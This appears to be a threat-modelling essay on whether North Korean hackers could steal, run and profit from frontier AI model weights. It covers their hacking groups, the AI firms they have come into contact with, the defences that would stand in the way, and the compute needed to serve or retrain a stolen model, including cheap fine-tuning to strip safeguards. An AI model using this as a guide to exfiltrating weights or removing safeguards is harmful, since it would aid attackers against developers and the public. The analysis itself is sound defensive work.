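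TraderTraitor's record gives a second estimate, which doesn't require guessing the chance of success because it already includes the months spent on failed attempts. The Bybit and KelpDAO thefts brought in about $1.8 billion, or $75 million a month over two years, a period that allows for preparation. Nobody outside North Korea knows how many teams shared the work. If there were ten, and they kept half of the money, each earned a little under $4 million a month, about twice the figure for weights in the starting case. Adding Binance would more than quadruple this estimate.

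The $3.5 billion from the Binance theft that escaped freezing is more than the monitoring team counted in 21 months of earlier thefts. If the launderers already have more than they can process, another stolen billion would only wait to be laundered, and the hackers would lose little by spending half a year trying to steal weights instead. An extra $100 million would also matter less to the regime, so it would more likely want the model for its own use than for sale.

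### Whether the same hackers would have to choose

The comparison is relevant only if the hackers who stole the weights would otherwise be stealing from a cryptocurrency exchange. That may not be the case, since North Korea has many hackers and they don't all do the same work.

There is good evidence that North Korea's hackers and remote workers mostly answer to different agencies. The pseudonymous security researcher samczsun, in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, traces TraderTraitor to the Reconnaissance General Bureau and most of the remote workers to the Munitions Industry Department, which is responsible for nuclear missiles. Indictments quoted in The Record's *North Korean IT workers seen using AI tools to scam firms* also link several workers to that department. The thieves themselves work in more than one group. TRM Labs thinks that a group distinct from TraderTraitor robbed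 Drift. Vardai reports in *DOJ moves to seize $1.2B from Binance hack, disrupts FaceStealer scam* that US officials blame the BlueNoroff hackers for FaceStealer, a campaign of faked video calls that stole more than $400 million in 18 months.

If a spying group such as Kimsuky tried to steal weights, it would give up some intelligence on foreign governments, and the price of cryptocurrency would be irrelevant. But the motive would not be money either. This possibility weakens the claim that exchanges keep all of North Korea's hackers too busy, but it does not explain what a spying group would want with a model.

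The financial case is much better for a remote worker. A 1 percent chance of a $1 million ransom is worth $10,000, slightly more than the $9,400 the worker earns in a month, so a worker who came across a valuable model would have good reason to copy it. The FBI says that these workers have copied employers' code to their own GitHub and cloud accounts. That is easy with source code because the files are small, but much harder with a frontier model of several terabytes. A smaller company's model might be small enough to copy this way, but it would also fetch less.

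According to Fortune (2026), North Korea's remote workers sometimes share intelligence with its hacking units to help them steal data or organise further thefts. Hackers who gained access to an AI developer this way would still have to choose between stealing weights and stealing cryptocurrency, but much of the work on the weights would already be done. If the access cut the remaining work from five months to two weeks, the weights in the starting case would be worth about $18 million per month of work, more than the $15 million from an exchange. Accidental access is therefore the most plausible way for weights to pay better than cryptocurrency, provided that someone would buy them.

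In the Binance theft, the company cut the hackers off from the first engineer's computer in June, but they used what they had learned about his team to return within about three months. They returned because they knew what a wallet engineer's computer was worth. An engineer at an AI company may well use the same tools, but hackers who infected his computer by chance would come back for the weights only if they had a similar idea of what the weights would sell for.

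### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a detailed public account of a North Korean break-in at a company that stored valuable model files, since investigators can often tell which folders intruders opened and what they copied. If the hackers had access to the models but took only wallet keys and passwords, that would be strong evidence that they saw no money in weights. If they copied the models and demanded a ransom, the demand would show what they thought the files were worth, and the developer's response would show whether anyone would pay it. A ransom that a developer paid to any thief, North Korean or not, would be a much better basis for the price than the $100 million guess.

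If North Korea's yearly haul from cryptocurrency theft fell to a few hundred million dollars for several years while its hackers kept attacking exchanges as often as before, its best teams would have a reason to look for something else to steal. A private sale of weights might leave no public trace, so a lack of reported sales would be much weaker evidence than a lack of ransom demands.

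## Whether weights fit what North Korea steals for its weapons programs

North Korea might steal model weights to help it build weapons, even though it earns far more from cryptocurrency than it could from weights. Some of its hackers copy technical files from foreign companies and research institutes for the engineers who build its missiles, submarines and drones. Investigators have described enough of these thefts to show what the engineers want, which gives some idea of whether they would want an AI model.

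### What the spies have taken

The fullest public account concerns Andariel. In July 2024 five American agencies, two South Korean ones and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued a joint warning about the group, the FBI's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024). They listed what it looks for:

- Defence: tanks, howitzers, warships, submarines, torpedoes and underwater drones.
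- Aerospace: fighter aircraft, drones, missiles, satellites and radar.
- Nuclear: uranium processing and enrichment, waste storage and power plants.
- Engineering: shipbuilding, robot arms, 3D printing, metal casting and machining.

Andariel takes documents including design drawings, contract specifications and bills of materials, which list every part of a product. The agencies concluded that one of its main jobs is to collect what the nuclear and defence programmes ask for. Michael Barnhart of the security firm Mandiant told Breaking Defense (2024) that when Kim Jong Un wants a missile programme, Andariel is the group that goes out to "find the blueprints".

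American prosecutors announced charges against one alleged member, Rim Jong Hyok, on the same day. According to the Justice Department's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks*, Rim and his colleagues spent ransoms from American hospitals on rented servers, which they used to attack other targets. These included American, South Korean and Taiwanese defence contractors, two US Air Force bases, the office of NASA's inspector general and a Chinese energy company. The hackers allegedly took terabytes of data, but the data prosecutors described is not very alarming: unclassified information about government employees, old technical information about military aircraft, intellectual property, and a limited amount of material on maritime and uranium-processing projects. No court has tested these allegations.

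The case suggests that North Korea's engineers find old aircraft data useful when their own aircraft are older. It also suggests that Andariel operates on little money. American authorities have recovered about $614,000 of ransom money in two seizures, which is surely only part of the total, but a unit that extorts hospitals to pay for its servers probably does not have a large budget.

The best-known nuclear theft is older, and its purpose is less clear. In December 2014, hackers broke into Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), which ran all of South Korea's nuclear power plants. The Independent reports that they sent 5,986 phishing emails to more than 3,500 employees over four days. According to 38 North's *Revisiting the 2014 Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power Hack* (2024), they took personal information about 10,000 employees, reactor blueprints and manuals, radiation estimates, and a confidential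 reactor-analysis code called SPACE. Prosecutors in Seoul attributed the attack to North Korea because the malware matched Kimsuky's. North Korea denied it, and KHNP said the leaked files contained no core technology.

The hackers then posted some of the documents on Twitter, posing as anti-nuclear activists, and threatened to publish more unless certain reactors closed by Christmas. *KHNP hacker demands money to withhold documents* (Dissent, 2015) reports that a hacker released more files the following March and demanded money for not passing information to other countries. 38 North thinks Kimsuky wanted both to frighten the public and to collect material for North Korea's own nuclear power programme. The publicity casts doubt on whether the drawings were the main target, since spies who hope to return do not usually announce a break-in.

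A 2016 theft from Daewoo Shipbuilding and Marine Engineering fits the needs of a weapons programme much better. According to 38 North, North Korean hackers took classified documents on the design and performance of South Korean warships, the Aegis weapons system and submarine missile technology. North Korea began building a new generation of submarines around the same time.

In March 2024, South Korea's National Intelligence Service also said that North Korean hackers had entered the servers of two makers of chipmaking equipment, one in December and the other in February, and stolen product design drawings and photographs of the companies' facilities (Claims Journal, 2024). The Asia Business Daily's *NIS* reports that the hackers mostly used legitimate programs already installed on the servers, which security software is less likely to notice. The agency attributed the thefts to North Korea's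 growing need for chips in its weapons and the difficulty of buying them under sanctions.

The most recent of these cases involves drones. *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), by the security company ESET, describes attacks on three defence companies, beginning in late March 2025. The targets were a metal engineering firm in southeastern Europe and two companies in central Europe, an aircraft parts maker and a defence company. The hackers offered employees attractive jobs and sent a job description with a doctored PDF reader to open it. The reader installed malware that gave the hackers full control of the computer.

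ESET attributes the attacks to Lazarus with high confidence, because the malware, the fake job offers and the type of company all match earlier campaigns. At least two of the companies work on drones, and one helps produce at least two models that Ukraine uses in the war, where North Korean soldiers may have encountered them. One of the malicious files had "Drone" in its internal name. But ESET does not report which files the hackers took, and can only hypothesise about what they were after.

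ESET also points to two North Korean drones, the Saetbyol-4 and the Saetbyol-9, that closely resemble the American Global Hawk and Reaper, and thinks hacking may have helped North Korea copy them. The resemblance is weak evidence of hacking, because an engineer can copy an aircraft's shape from photographs. Photographs don't show how to make the parts, though, and ESET suspects the hackers wanted this kind of manufacturing knowledge in 2025, when North Korea was reportedly preparing to mass-produce drones.

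### How weights differ from a blueprint

In nearly all of these cases, the hackers went after files about something North Korea was already building or trying to build. The files are useful because the country's shipyards, drone workshops and enrichment plants have engineers who can read a drawing, learn why a part has its shape, and adapt it to the materials they have.

Weights are much harder to learn from, since they reveal only part of how the developer made them. AI's closest equivalent to a blueprint is the training recipe, which consists of the code, the data preparation and the notes on what worked. If North Korea's spies approached AI the way they approach submarines, they would look for the recipe first. The chip-equipment thefts show the same preference, since the hackers responded to a shortage of chips by stealing drawings of the machines that make them.

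North Korea's past thefts suggest that its spies would want a model's training methods, although a country short of computing power could do more with the weights. If the spies asked weapons engineers what the engineers could use, they might decide that neither was worth stealing.

Some of what the hackers have collected resembles model weights more closely than drawings do. SPACE, for example, is software that calculates how heat and coolant behave inside a reactor, and an engineer can run it without knowing how every part works. Andariel's list also includes "modeling and simulation services". A large language model would be a far more general tool, which a weapons engineer could ask to explain an unfamiliar alloy, translate a manual or write a simulation. On this view, weights do fit what North Korea steals for its weapons programmes, because they could help the people who design weapons.

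This comparison has limits. Engineers trust a reactor code because its makers have checked it against experiments, but a language model's wrong answers can look as good as its right ones. North Korea could also get much of this help from a free open-weight model, and a stolen frontier model would do better mainly on hard technical questions.

North Korea's spies may have more use for a model than its weapons engineers do. Andariel has allegedly stolen terabytes of documents, many presumably in English, which someone has to search for useful pages. The 2024 warning noted the group's poor English, including malware that repeatedly misspelled "Microsoft Corporation" as "Microsoft Cooperation". A model that could translate and search the stolen files would save a great deal of work, but free models can do this well enough, and Kimsuky may already be using them for it.

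Nevo's main fear about rogue states was that a model would help them make biological weapons, but the published record of North Korean spying gives that fear little support. The agencies' detailed list of Andariel's targets contains nothing about pathogens, and they describe medical companies as a lesser target, though North Korea may assign such work to a group that outsiders know less about. North Korea's nuclear programme had carried out six test explosions by 2017, before any chatbot could have helped much. Andariel's interest in enrichment suggests that the programme needs better equipment for making nuclear material, which a model can give advice about but cannot supply.

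### Signs that AI is joining the list

The 2024 warning did not mention AI models, but it is more than two years old, and Kim has since repeatedly told his scientists to put AI into weapons. *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (Sobhan, 2025) cites the state news agency's account of a visit in March 2025, when Kim said that unmanned equipment and AI should be "top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces. That September, after watching an attack drone destroy a target, he ordered the rapid development of "newly-introduced" AI technology, according to The Standard. It is unclear from this phrase whether North Korea developed the technology itself or got it from abroad.

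He returned to the subject on 29 October 2026, the day of the Binance theft. EconoTimes' *Kim Urges Drone Superiority and AI in North Korean Military Modernization* (2026) reports that he called for faster drone development and military use of AI at an exhibition of unmanned aircraft. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) quotes him as wanting "absolute superiority" in drone technology. According to Sputnik's *朝中社：金正恩呼吁加速发展人工智能无人武器装备* (2026), he also urged the country's scientists to achieve major results in unmanned aviation and defence AI.

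All of these remarks come from North Korean state media, which aim to impress foreigners. A drone they describe as using AI might recognise targets by itself or do very little. Still, Kim has given much the same order for 19 months, which makes it more likely that he means it. If Barnhart is right that Andariel looks for whatever Kim wants built, the group has probably received requests about AI by now.

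The timing of ESET's case does not show that Kim's orders set off the spying. The attacks on European companies began in March 2025, the same month as his remarks, so the hackers must have prepared them earlier. ESET also found a similar campaign against aerospace companies in 2020, and it traces North Korea's drone programme back more than a decade. The orders and the thefts probably both come from that longer effort, to which AI is a fairly recent addition.

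The clearest known case of North Korean access to an AI company's files involves a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The Justice Department said in June 2025, when it announced charges, that someone abroad had used the company's laptop to access its files without authorisation between 19 January and 2 April 2024. The stolen data included technical information marked as subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology. The theft was part of a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to place fake remote workers at more than 100 American companies. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that two New Jersey men who ran the American side were sentenced to nine years and just under eight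 years in prison.

This is weaker evidence of an interest in AI than it appears. The department describes the scheme as a way to earn money, and with more than 100 employers, the workers could easily have ended up at an AI company by chance. Neither announcement mentions model weights. The department does not name the person who took the files or say who eventually received them.

The theft is still worrying because, according to samczsun, most such workers report to the department responsible for nuclear missiles. A worker who found controlled military data could easily find someone who wanted it. A worker at a company that builds AI into military equipment would be much more likely to find something useful for Kim's drones than a worker at a frontier developer.

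### Large models and small ones

Whether Kim's orders give North Korea a reason to steal frontier weights depends on what kind of AI he needs. North Korea may want the best AI available for its weapons, or it may want small models for drones and targeting, which it could not get by stealing from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The second reading has the better technical argument. An attack drone that finds its own target typically has a camera that sends images to a small onboard computer, where a neural network marks anything that looks like a vehicle. Other software follows the chosen vehicle from one image to the next and adjusts the drone's course. This has to happen many times a second, and it has to happen on the drone because jamming can cut the radio link to the operator. A network that recognises vehicles can take up less than 50 megabytes. A frontier model of two terabytes would be at least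 40,000 times as large, far too big for the drone's computer and far too slow for the job.

North Korea would not need to steal the design of such a network either, because researchers have published many good ones. It would need thousands of aerial pictures of the vehicles it wants to hit, taken in different weather and from different angles, with the vehicles marked. It would also need a cheap computer that can survive the flight, and a lot of testing. It can gather some of this at the front. Sobhan notes that, according to South Korea, the North Korean troops fighting for Russia are gaining valuable experience of drone warfare. Companies that make drones have the rest. One of ESET's three victims reportedly designs drone software, so it may well have had code and test data that would be more useful to Kim's engineers than any chatbot.

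Software that searches satellite photographs for targets can run on the ground, so it can be larger. Even on the ground, a specialised model usually takes less computing power to run and is easier to test than a general one, and the user's main shortage is of labelled pictures.

A frontier model could help North Korea build the small models for its drones. It could write and debug their software and label pictures much faster than people can, which is the strongest reason for a drone programme to want one. But free models can also do this work, and waiting a few months for better ones would matter less than a shortage of computers or test flights.

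Their other reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that very advanced AI would invent new weapons. That argument does not depend on what drones need today. If models became much better than North Korea's own engineers at designing missiles or submarines, and free models lagged well behind, weights would become more valuable to a weapons programme than any set of blueprints. But North Korea would still need the means to run the model and the factories to build what it designed.

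Kim might also order the theft without any engineer asking for it. He has called for "absolute superiority" in drones, a goal that a cautious planner would not set for a country as poor as his. If he heard that American companies had built models too dangerous to release, he might want one for that reason alone. Outsiders cannot rule this out because they do not know what his advisers tell him about AI.

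For now, the second reading fits the evidence better. In each of his reported speeches, Kim spoke of AI together with unmanned weapons, and the known thefts closest to this aim were from military equipment makers. Targeting a frontier developer would be a change for North Korea's spies, although the call for results in "defence AI" is vague enough to cover that.

### Evidence that would decide between the readings

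A new joint warning about Andariel would be the best public test. The 2024 list included items as specific as mechanical arms and metal moulding, so the agencies would probably have mentioned AI models if they had seen the group collecting them. If an updated list included drone vision software and labelled images, that would support the view that North Korea wants small models. If it included language models or the companies that train them, weights would have become part of what North Korea steals for its weapons programmes.

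Andariel's tools could provide more direct evidence. The agencies say that the group uses a program that lists the name, size and date of every file on a computer's drives for the hackers to review. A frontier model's weights would stand out in such a list because of their size. If investigators recovered a list from a company that stored large models, and could see which files the hackers then copied, they would learn whether the hackers knew what the weights were and wanted them.

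If Ukraine or South Korea recovered a North Korean attack drone that could find its own targets, engineers could examine the neural network on its computer and perhaps tell whether North Korea had trained it from scratch, adapted a published one or taken it from a foreign company. They would learn little about whether a larger model had helped write the drone's software.

State media might also report that North Korean institutes were using a large AI model to design weapons, since Kim would have reason to boast about it. Outsiders would then want to know where the model came from. They could compare it with open models, whose weights are published, but only if they could obtain a copy of the North Korean model or at least query it.

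## Whether its hackers could reach the weights of a frontier developer

Whether North Korea's hackers could steal weights from a frontier developer depends on how much skill and effort the country can put into one operation, and on the defenses between the computers its hackers usually infect and the servers that hold the weights.

### North Korea in RAND's categories

RAND's definitions don't mention any country, so it is sensible to place North Korea by grading what its hackers have done. An operation can fall between two categories because the categories are "thresholds along a continuum of capabilities".

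| Kind of operation | What outsiders know about it | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Fake job tests sent to thousands of programmers | Little work per victim, and almost any victim will do | OC2 |
| Fake remote workers | Modest hacking skills, but real logins | OC3, as insiders |
| Andariel's thefts from arms makers | A skilled team that pays for servers with ransom money | OC3, perhaps OC4 |
| TraderTraitor's largest thefts | Months of work on one company, with launderers ready | OC4 |
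| 1,000 people working for years on one target | No known North Korean case | OC5 |

The first three rows describe North Korea's ordinary operations, and a developer at SL3 should stop most of them. The fourth is debatable because outsiders do not know how many people worked on the Binance theft. If it was ten, the operation would fit RAND's description of OC3, which allows ten experienced professionals several months.

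OC4 fits better because TraderTraitor has state support. Its hackers need not fear arrest at home, and the government could give them more people if it cared enough about a target. The government could also afford the $10 million that RAND allows for such an operation. US prosecutors' figures imply that a fake remote worker earns $9,400 a month, so taking 100 of them off paid work for a year would cost about $11 million in lost wages.

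OC5 is probably out of reach. Since the Bybit theft, North Korea could fund the $1 billion budget that RAND assigns to the category, but OC5 also assumes skills years ahead of public knowledge. The country's best-known recent thefts began when someone was tricked into running a malicious file. Criminals use the same trick, though few are as good at it. North Korea may have more advanced methods that it hasn't needed because the simple ones keep working.

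*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals seeking money to well-resourced states. North Korea fits this range poorly because it is a state whose most elaborate known operations are for money. A developer who assumes that financially motivated attackers are weak would underestimate it.

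On this grading, a developer needs about SL4 to withstand a high-priority North Korean operation. RAND leaves open how well SL3 would protect against attackers at OC4, because its experts disagreed. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 and Google perhaps at SL3, so North Korea's best hackers would have had a fair chance then. The developers have since promised stronger protection, but outsiders cannot easily check how much of it is in place.

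### Contact with the AI industry

The fake remote workers have had the most contact with AI companies. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, tracked more than 130 false identities for Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. By mid-2025 the people behind these identities had attended over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies. From mid-2023 they interviewed much more often at AI companies, including businesses adding AI to existing products. Conant and Tilley think the workers were probably just applying wherever there were jobs, because AI companies were hiring heavily. The report does not name any AI developer.

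The interview numbers support that explanation. The workers averaged 1.3 interviews per company, whereas people trying to get into a few frontier developers would have gone back to the same ones repeatedly. Conant and Tilley estimate that at most 10 percent of the candidates got a second interview. They add that the 130 identities they studied are only a small sample of those in use.

Nisos (2026), a firm that investigates the risks employees pose to companies, identified a group of up to 22 such workers who sent 166,893 job applications and attended at least 21,645 interviews. They received 76 offers between December 2024 and September 2025, and about 43 percent of the organisations that made the offers were technology companies. Nisos discovered the group after someone applied to work there as an AI architect.

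One offer for every 285 interviews is enough for workers who will take any job, but at that rate it is hard to get hired at a particular company. Even if a frontier developer screened applicants no better than the average employer, the workers would need about 100 interviews there for a 30 percent chance of an offer, and the recruiters would probably have noticed something by then. An applicant who was hired might also get a job that had nothing to do with the weights.

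Infected software packages have brought North Korean hackers closer to a frontier developer. On 31 March 2026, hackers took over the account of a programmer who maintained Axios, a free software library that programs use to send requests over the internet. CrowdStrike (2026) counts 100 million downloads of Axios a week. The hackers published two versions that installed a backdoor on the computers that ran them. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group that it calls UNC1069 (The Hacker News, 2026).

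One of those computers was running an automated process that prepares OpenAI's Mac apps. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the process downloaded and ran an infected version of Axios. It had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI, which a thief could have used to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the hackers probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran, but replaced it anyway. It blamed its own configuration, which let the process download new versions of Axios automatically, with no waiting period.

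OpenAI also found no evidence that the hackers had reached user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. These are the company's own conclusions, though an outside forensics firm helped it investigate. OpenAI did not say who was behind the attack. If Google is right that it was North Korea, this seems to be the only publicly documented case of North Korean malware running inside a frontier developer's systems. The hackers attacked everyone who used Axios, not OpenAI in particular, and the malware ran in a process for signing Mac apps, which is far removed from the weights.

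In June 2026 hackers attacked Mastra in a similar way. Mastra is a free set of tools for building AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. CrowdStrike (2026) says the hackers added a malicious package to 131 of Mastra's packages. It blames Stardust Chollima, the North Korean group it also blames for the Axios attack. Microsoft calls roughly the same hackers Sapphire Sleet.

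Mastra has far fewer users than Axios, but nearly all of them are building something with AI. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) notes that the computers used for such work may hold source code, cloud passwords, access to models and connections to the systems that serve customers. Most companies that build agents pay to use a frontier developer's model, though, so a thief would gain their access to the model but not its weights. No frontier developer appears to have reported an infection through Mastra.

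In June 2026 CrowdStrike attributed 47 percent of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions" against technology companies to Famous Chollima, its name for a group behind many of the fake remote workers. In an interactive intrusion, a person, not an automated program, works inside the victim's systems. The 47 percent excludes intrusions by ordinary criminals. Attackers after money carried out 65 percent of all interactive intrusions against these companies, and if none of those were North Korean, Famous Chollima's share of the total would be at most about 16 percent.

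A fake worker who logs in every day to write code presumably counts as an intruder, so the figure may reflect how many jobs North Koreans hold more than what they steal. CrowdStrike says they aim to earn money for the regime, and that Chinese groups are the ones stealing AI technology. But by its count, incidents linked to North Korea rose by more than 130 percent in 2025.

### The victims on the hackers' own servers

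In August 2026, Vangelis Stykas of the security company Kumio told the Black Hat conference that he had spent nearly two years inside servers that North Korean hackers used for fake job interviews. He could also read some of their messages, because several of the hackers had infected their own computers. Privacy Guides' *North Korean Hackers Breached Over 1,600 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that he found evidence of 1,640 compromised companies in 57 countries.

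The total is uncertain. The pseudonymous analyst cyberwarrior76 (2026) points out in *INSIDE THE MACHINE* that Stykas inferred it from traces on the hackers' servers and has not published his definition of an affected company. The analyst prefers a figure of at least 175, the number of organisations whose stolen credentials still worked when tested during Stykas's research. Stykas also judged that 700 to 800 companies were severely exposed, meaning the hackers could have taken control of servers or cloud accounts, whether or not they did.

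None of the publicly named victims is a frontier developer. SecurityLab's *Два года в тылу врага* (2026) lists eight, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the phone maker Oppo, Boston Children's Hospital and the government of Flanders. Eight of 1,640 victims is a tiny sample, but reporters would surely have led with OpenAI or Anthropic if Stykas had named either. He may have withheld some names.

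Stykas examined about five terabytes in all, so a stolen model of two terabytes would have made up 40 percent of the data and would have been hard to overlook. This is decent evidence that these particular hackers had not left a stolen frontier model on those servers. We can infer little from it about TraderTraitor or the spying groups, which may keep what they steal elsewhere.

The most worrying part of the disclosure is the contractors, one of whom held keys to 30 organisations, according to SecurityLab. Cyberwarrior76 reports that Coinbase and Boston Children's Hospital both traced their exposure to a contractor's device or a personal device outside their own systems. A frontier developer might not know which other clients its contractors work for.

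### From a laptop to the weights

A North Korean hacker who controls the computer of an engineer at a frontier developer can probably read her messages and code and use any passwords stored on it. Whether he can get the weights depends mostly on how the developer has arranged four things.

- **Access limits.** RAND points out that most work on a model does not require free access to the whole file, which is why staff at an SL3 developer reach it only through software that makes copying hard. A hacker using an engineer's login would face the same restriction.
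- **Monitoring.** The developer can record who touches the weights and look for anything unusual, such as a login at an odd hour or a request for far more data than a job requires. This works only if someone notices the warning and acts on it in time.
- **Isolation.** The developer can keep the weights on servers that an ordinary work computer cannot reach, so that infecting the computer is only the first of several break-ins. Even at SL5 the copies that serve customers stay connected to something, because customers expect to use the models online at any time.
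- **File size.** The limits on outgoing data at SL4 rely on the file being so large. At a steady 100 megabits a second, two terabytes would take about 44 hours to copy. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, it would take about six months.

Research published in 2026 finds that file size is a weaker obstacle than RAND assumed. A developer that depended mainly on size should therefore rely more on the other three protections.

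How much an infected computer helps a hacker reach the weights depends on whose it is. Infecting the computer of one of the roughly 1,000 employees who, by Dean's estimate, could work with the weights would get a hacker past much of the first barrier. A recruiter's laptop would be almost useless except for identifying the right engineers. A contractor's login usually gives even less access. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos with help from a contractor's employee could use the model, but nothing suggests that they could copy it.

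The methods behind a model are much easier to reach than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that these methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An engineer's laptop may hold many of them, so a chance infection is most likely to yield methods. These would be less useful to North Korea than weights, because it has few chips for training.

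### Opportunists and patient thieves

Most of the record suggests that North Korea's hackers attack many targets and stop once they have emptied a victim's wallet. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea used job interviews to deploy malware on 30,000 devices* reports a warning by security agencies in Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany about a group they call WaterPlum. The group infected more than 30,000 devices in 100 countries through fake job tests, some in the names of real AI companies, and stole $10.71 million. That is about $360 per device, too little to fund much study of each victim.

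The hackers whom Stykas watched were just as single-minded. cyberwarrior76 notes that they had full control of systems at a children's hospital that held millions of health records, but took only cryptocurrency. They were also careless. They protected archives of stolen files with the password "2024" and failed to notice an outsider for 22 months.

TraderTraitor's record is very different. According to a talk at the security conference LABScon, the group spent March and April 2026 inside a cryptocurrency organisation and gained the ability to create the organisation's tokens for itself, which caused huge losses. It got in by giving one developer a malicious coding project, much as the Binance theft began with a fake job interview. Patient and careless thieves both get in this way, so a company that finds an infected laptop cannot tell at first which kind it is dealing with.

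The thefts from exchanges are the best evidence that North Korea could reach model weights. Large exchanges have a few extremely valuable secrets to protect, professional security teams and years of warnings about North Korea, yet several have lost enormous sums. Frontier developers have had less practice against these hackers. However, the thieves at Binance only needed its systems to send coins, which is routine for an exchange, and most of the money was gone in about 20 minutes. Copying terabytes of weights would take longer and look less like normal business.

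The usual measures of security are also less reassuring against patient hackers. Dean's test for each level covers only two months, and a company that just passes has a 95 percent chance of holding out that long. If the odds stay the same for every further two months, its chance of holding out falls to 88 percent over five months, the time the Binance theft took, and to about 74 percent over a year. The odds may change, since both the hackers and the company learn from each failure.

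The hackers might also gain access to a developer by accident. If the world has about 30 million programmers, WaterPlum infected around one in a thousand, so by chance about one of the 1,000 employees Dean counted at a developer would be infected. The true figure is probably lower, because people with excellent jobs at AI companies have less reason to answer a stranger's job advertisement and their employers protect work computers better. Still, WaterPlum is only one group, the malware can stay on a computer for months, and Tom's Hardware points out that victims may take an infected computer to their next job.

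An infection like that would threaten the weights only if the access reached someone who wanted them. Marcus Hutchins, of the security firm Expel, has warned that a spying team could use access the cryptocurrency thieves keep, and that one person handing it over would be enough. cyberwarrior76, who relays the warning, thinks most of this access will stay unused for now, because using it for spying would distract the thieves from making money. Conant and Tilley see early signs that North Korea is using its remote workers' jobs for data theft and extortion, though this falls short of passing a login to a team that steals AI models.

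The evidence suggests that North Korea could reach a frontier developer's weights if its government made them a priority and gave the job to a team like TraderTraitor. Against a developer at SL2 or SL3, a campaign of several months might have a 10 to 30 percent chance of success, though that range is a guess. Success would be much less likely at SL4. An accidental infection at a frontier developer is far more likely than a deliberate campaign, and may already have happened more than once. But it would probably expose the weights less than 1 percent of the time.

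### What would narrow the range

A frontier developer could test much of this by hiring a team of ten or twenty outside experts to try to reach its weights using TraderTraitor's tricks. The test would need to last at least five months, because a short one would miss the advantage of patience. The developer could publish the result and roughly how far the testers got without explaining how they did it. If several such teams failed at different developers, an estimate of 10 percent would look too high even for a serious campaign.

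Stykas could say whether any of the 1,640 companies was a frontier developer, or a contractor to one, without naming it. Kumio's data might show whether the hackers treated any such company differently from the others. If they had an AI developer's credentials for months and only searched for wallets, the sceptical view would be much stronger. The companies that installed infected versions of Axios or Mastra could also help by disclosing what the hackers did next.

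Investigators might instead find that Andariel or Kimsuky had entered a company with credentials that WaterPlum or a fake remote worker had stolen months before. One such case would show that handovers are possible, and several would suggest that they are routine. Any infected programmer at an AI company could then be the starting point for a spying operation, and the 1 percent estimate would be too low.

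## Whether North Korea could run a stolen model and gain from it

If North Korea's hackers copied a frontier developer's weights, they would have a file of a terabyte or more and would need suitable chips to run it. It is easier to estimate how many chips they would need than to tell whether the model would do anything for them that free models and ordinary ChatGPT accounts don't already do.

### The chips a large model needs

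Frontier developers keep the size of their models secret, so the estimate has to use a model whose size is public. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, has about 1.05 trillion weights. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the file is 2.1 terabytes. A thief can shrink the file by rounding the weights, a technique called quantisation. At 8 bits each, the weights take 1.05 terabytes, and at 4 bits, 525 gigabytes. Rounding makes the answers worse, usually by very little at 8 bits and by more at 4.

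The model answers at a useful speed only if its weights are held in the accelerators' own memory. A common AI server has eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in all. The 4-bit version fits in one server with 115 gigabytes to spare, the 8-bit version needs two servers, and the full version needs four.

The spare memory limits how many conversations a server can handle at once, because the software must store data for each one in what is called the key-value cache. If an ordinary conversation takes 2 gigabytes of cache, one server can handle about 50 at once. A hacker using the model to search a large program for flaws needs a much larger cache. At 30 gigabytes per search, the server can run three at once.

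Speed is not a serious problem at this scale. Nvidia's H100, the best-known accelerator of this size, can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so eight of them can read about 27. Even if the model used every weight for every token, the server could produce up to 50 tokens a second in one conversation, or a page of text in about 15 seconds. Real servers are slower than this, but many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them much faster.

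The number of servers North Korea would need depends mostly on whether it wants the model for a few hackers, for a service that thousands of people use, or as a starting point for further training. The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* reports that experts estimate TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members. Segye Ilbo's *北 해킹조직. AI 활용 정착 단계…사이버공격 역량 확대* puts North Korea's whole cyber workforce at about 8,400 in August 2024. For the general public, Martyn Williams of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, estimates in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025) that the country has 6.5 to 7 million mobile subscribers. The table uses these figures and the Mistral model.

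| Use | What must fit in memory | Servers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen hackers asking questions | Weights at 4 bits, 525 GB | 1 | 8 |
| The same dozen, each running one long search for flaws | Four copies at 4 bits | 4 | 32 |
| One in ten of the state's hackers at once (840 people) | 17 copies at 4 bits | 17 | 136 |
| One in a thousand phone subscribers at once (6,500 people) | 130 copies at 4 bits | 130 | 1,040 |
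| Light further training, to remove safeguards | Weights at 16 bits, 2.1 TB | 4 | 32 |
| Retraining every weight | 16.8 TB | 27 | 216 |

Retraining takes so much memory because, for every weight, the software stores a precise copy, the latest correction and two running averages of earlier corrections, at four bytes each. The 27 servers are only the minimum needed to start, and finishing in a reasonable time would take many more. North Korea would also have to collect training data. Removing safeguards takes much less computing, since the thief can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on.

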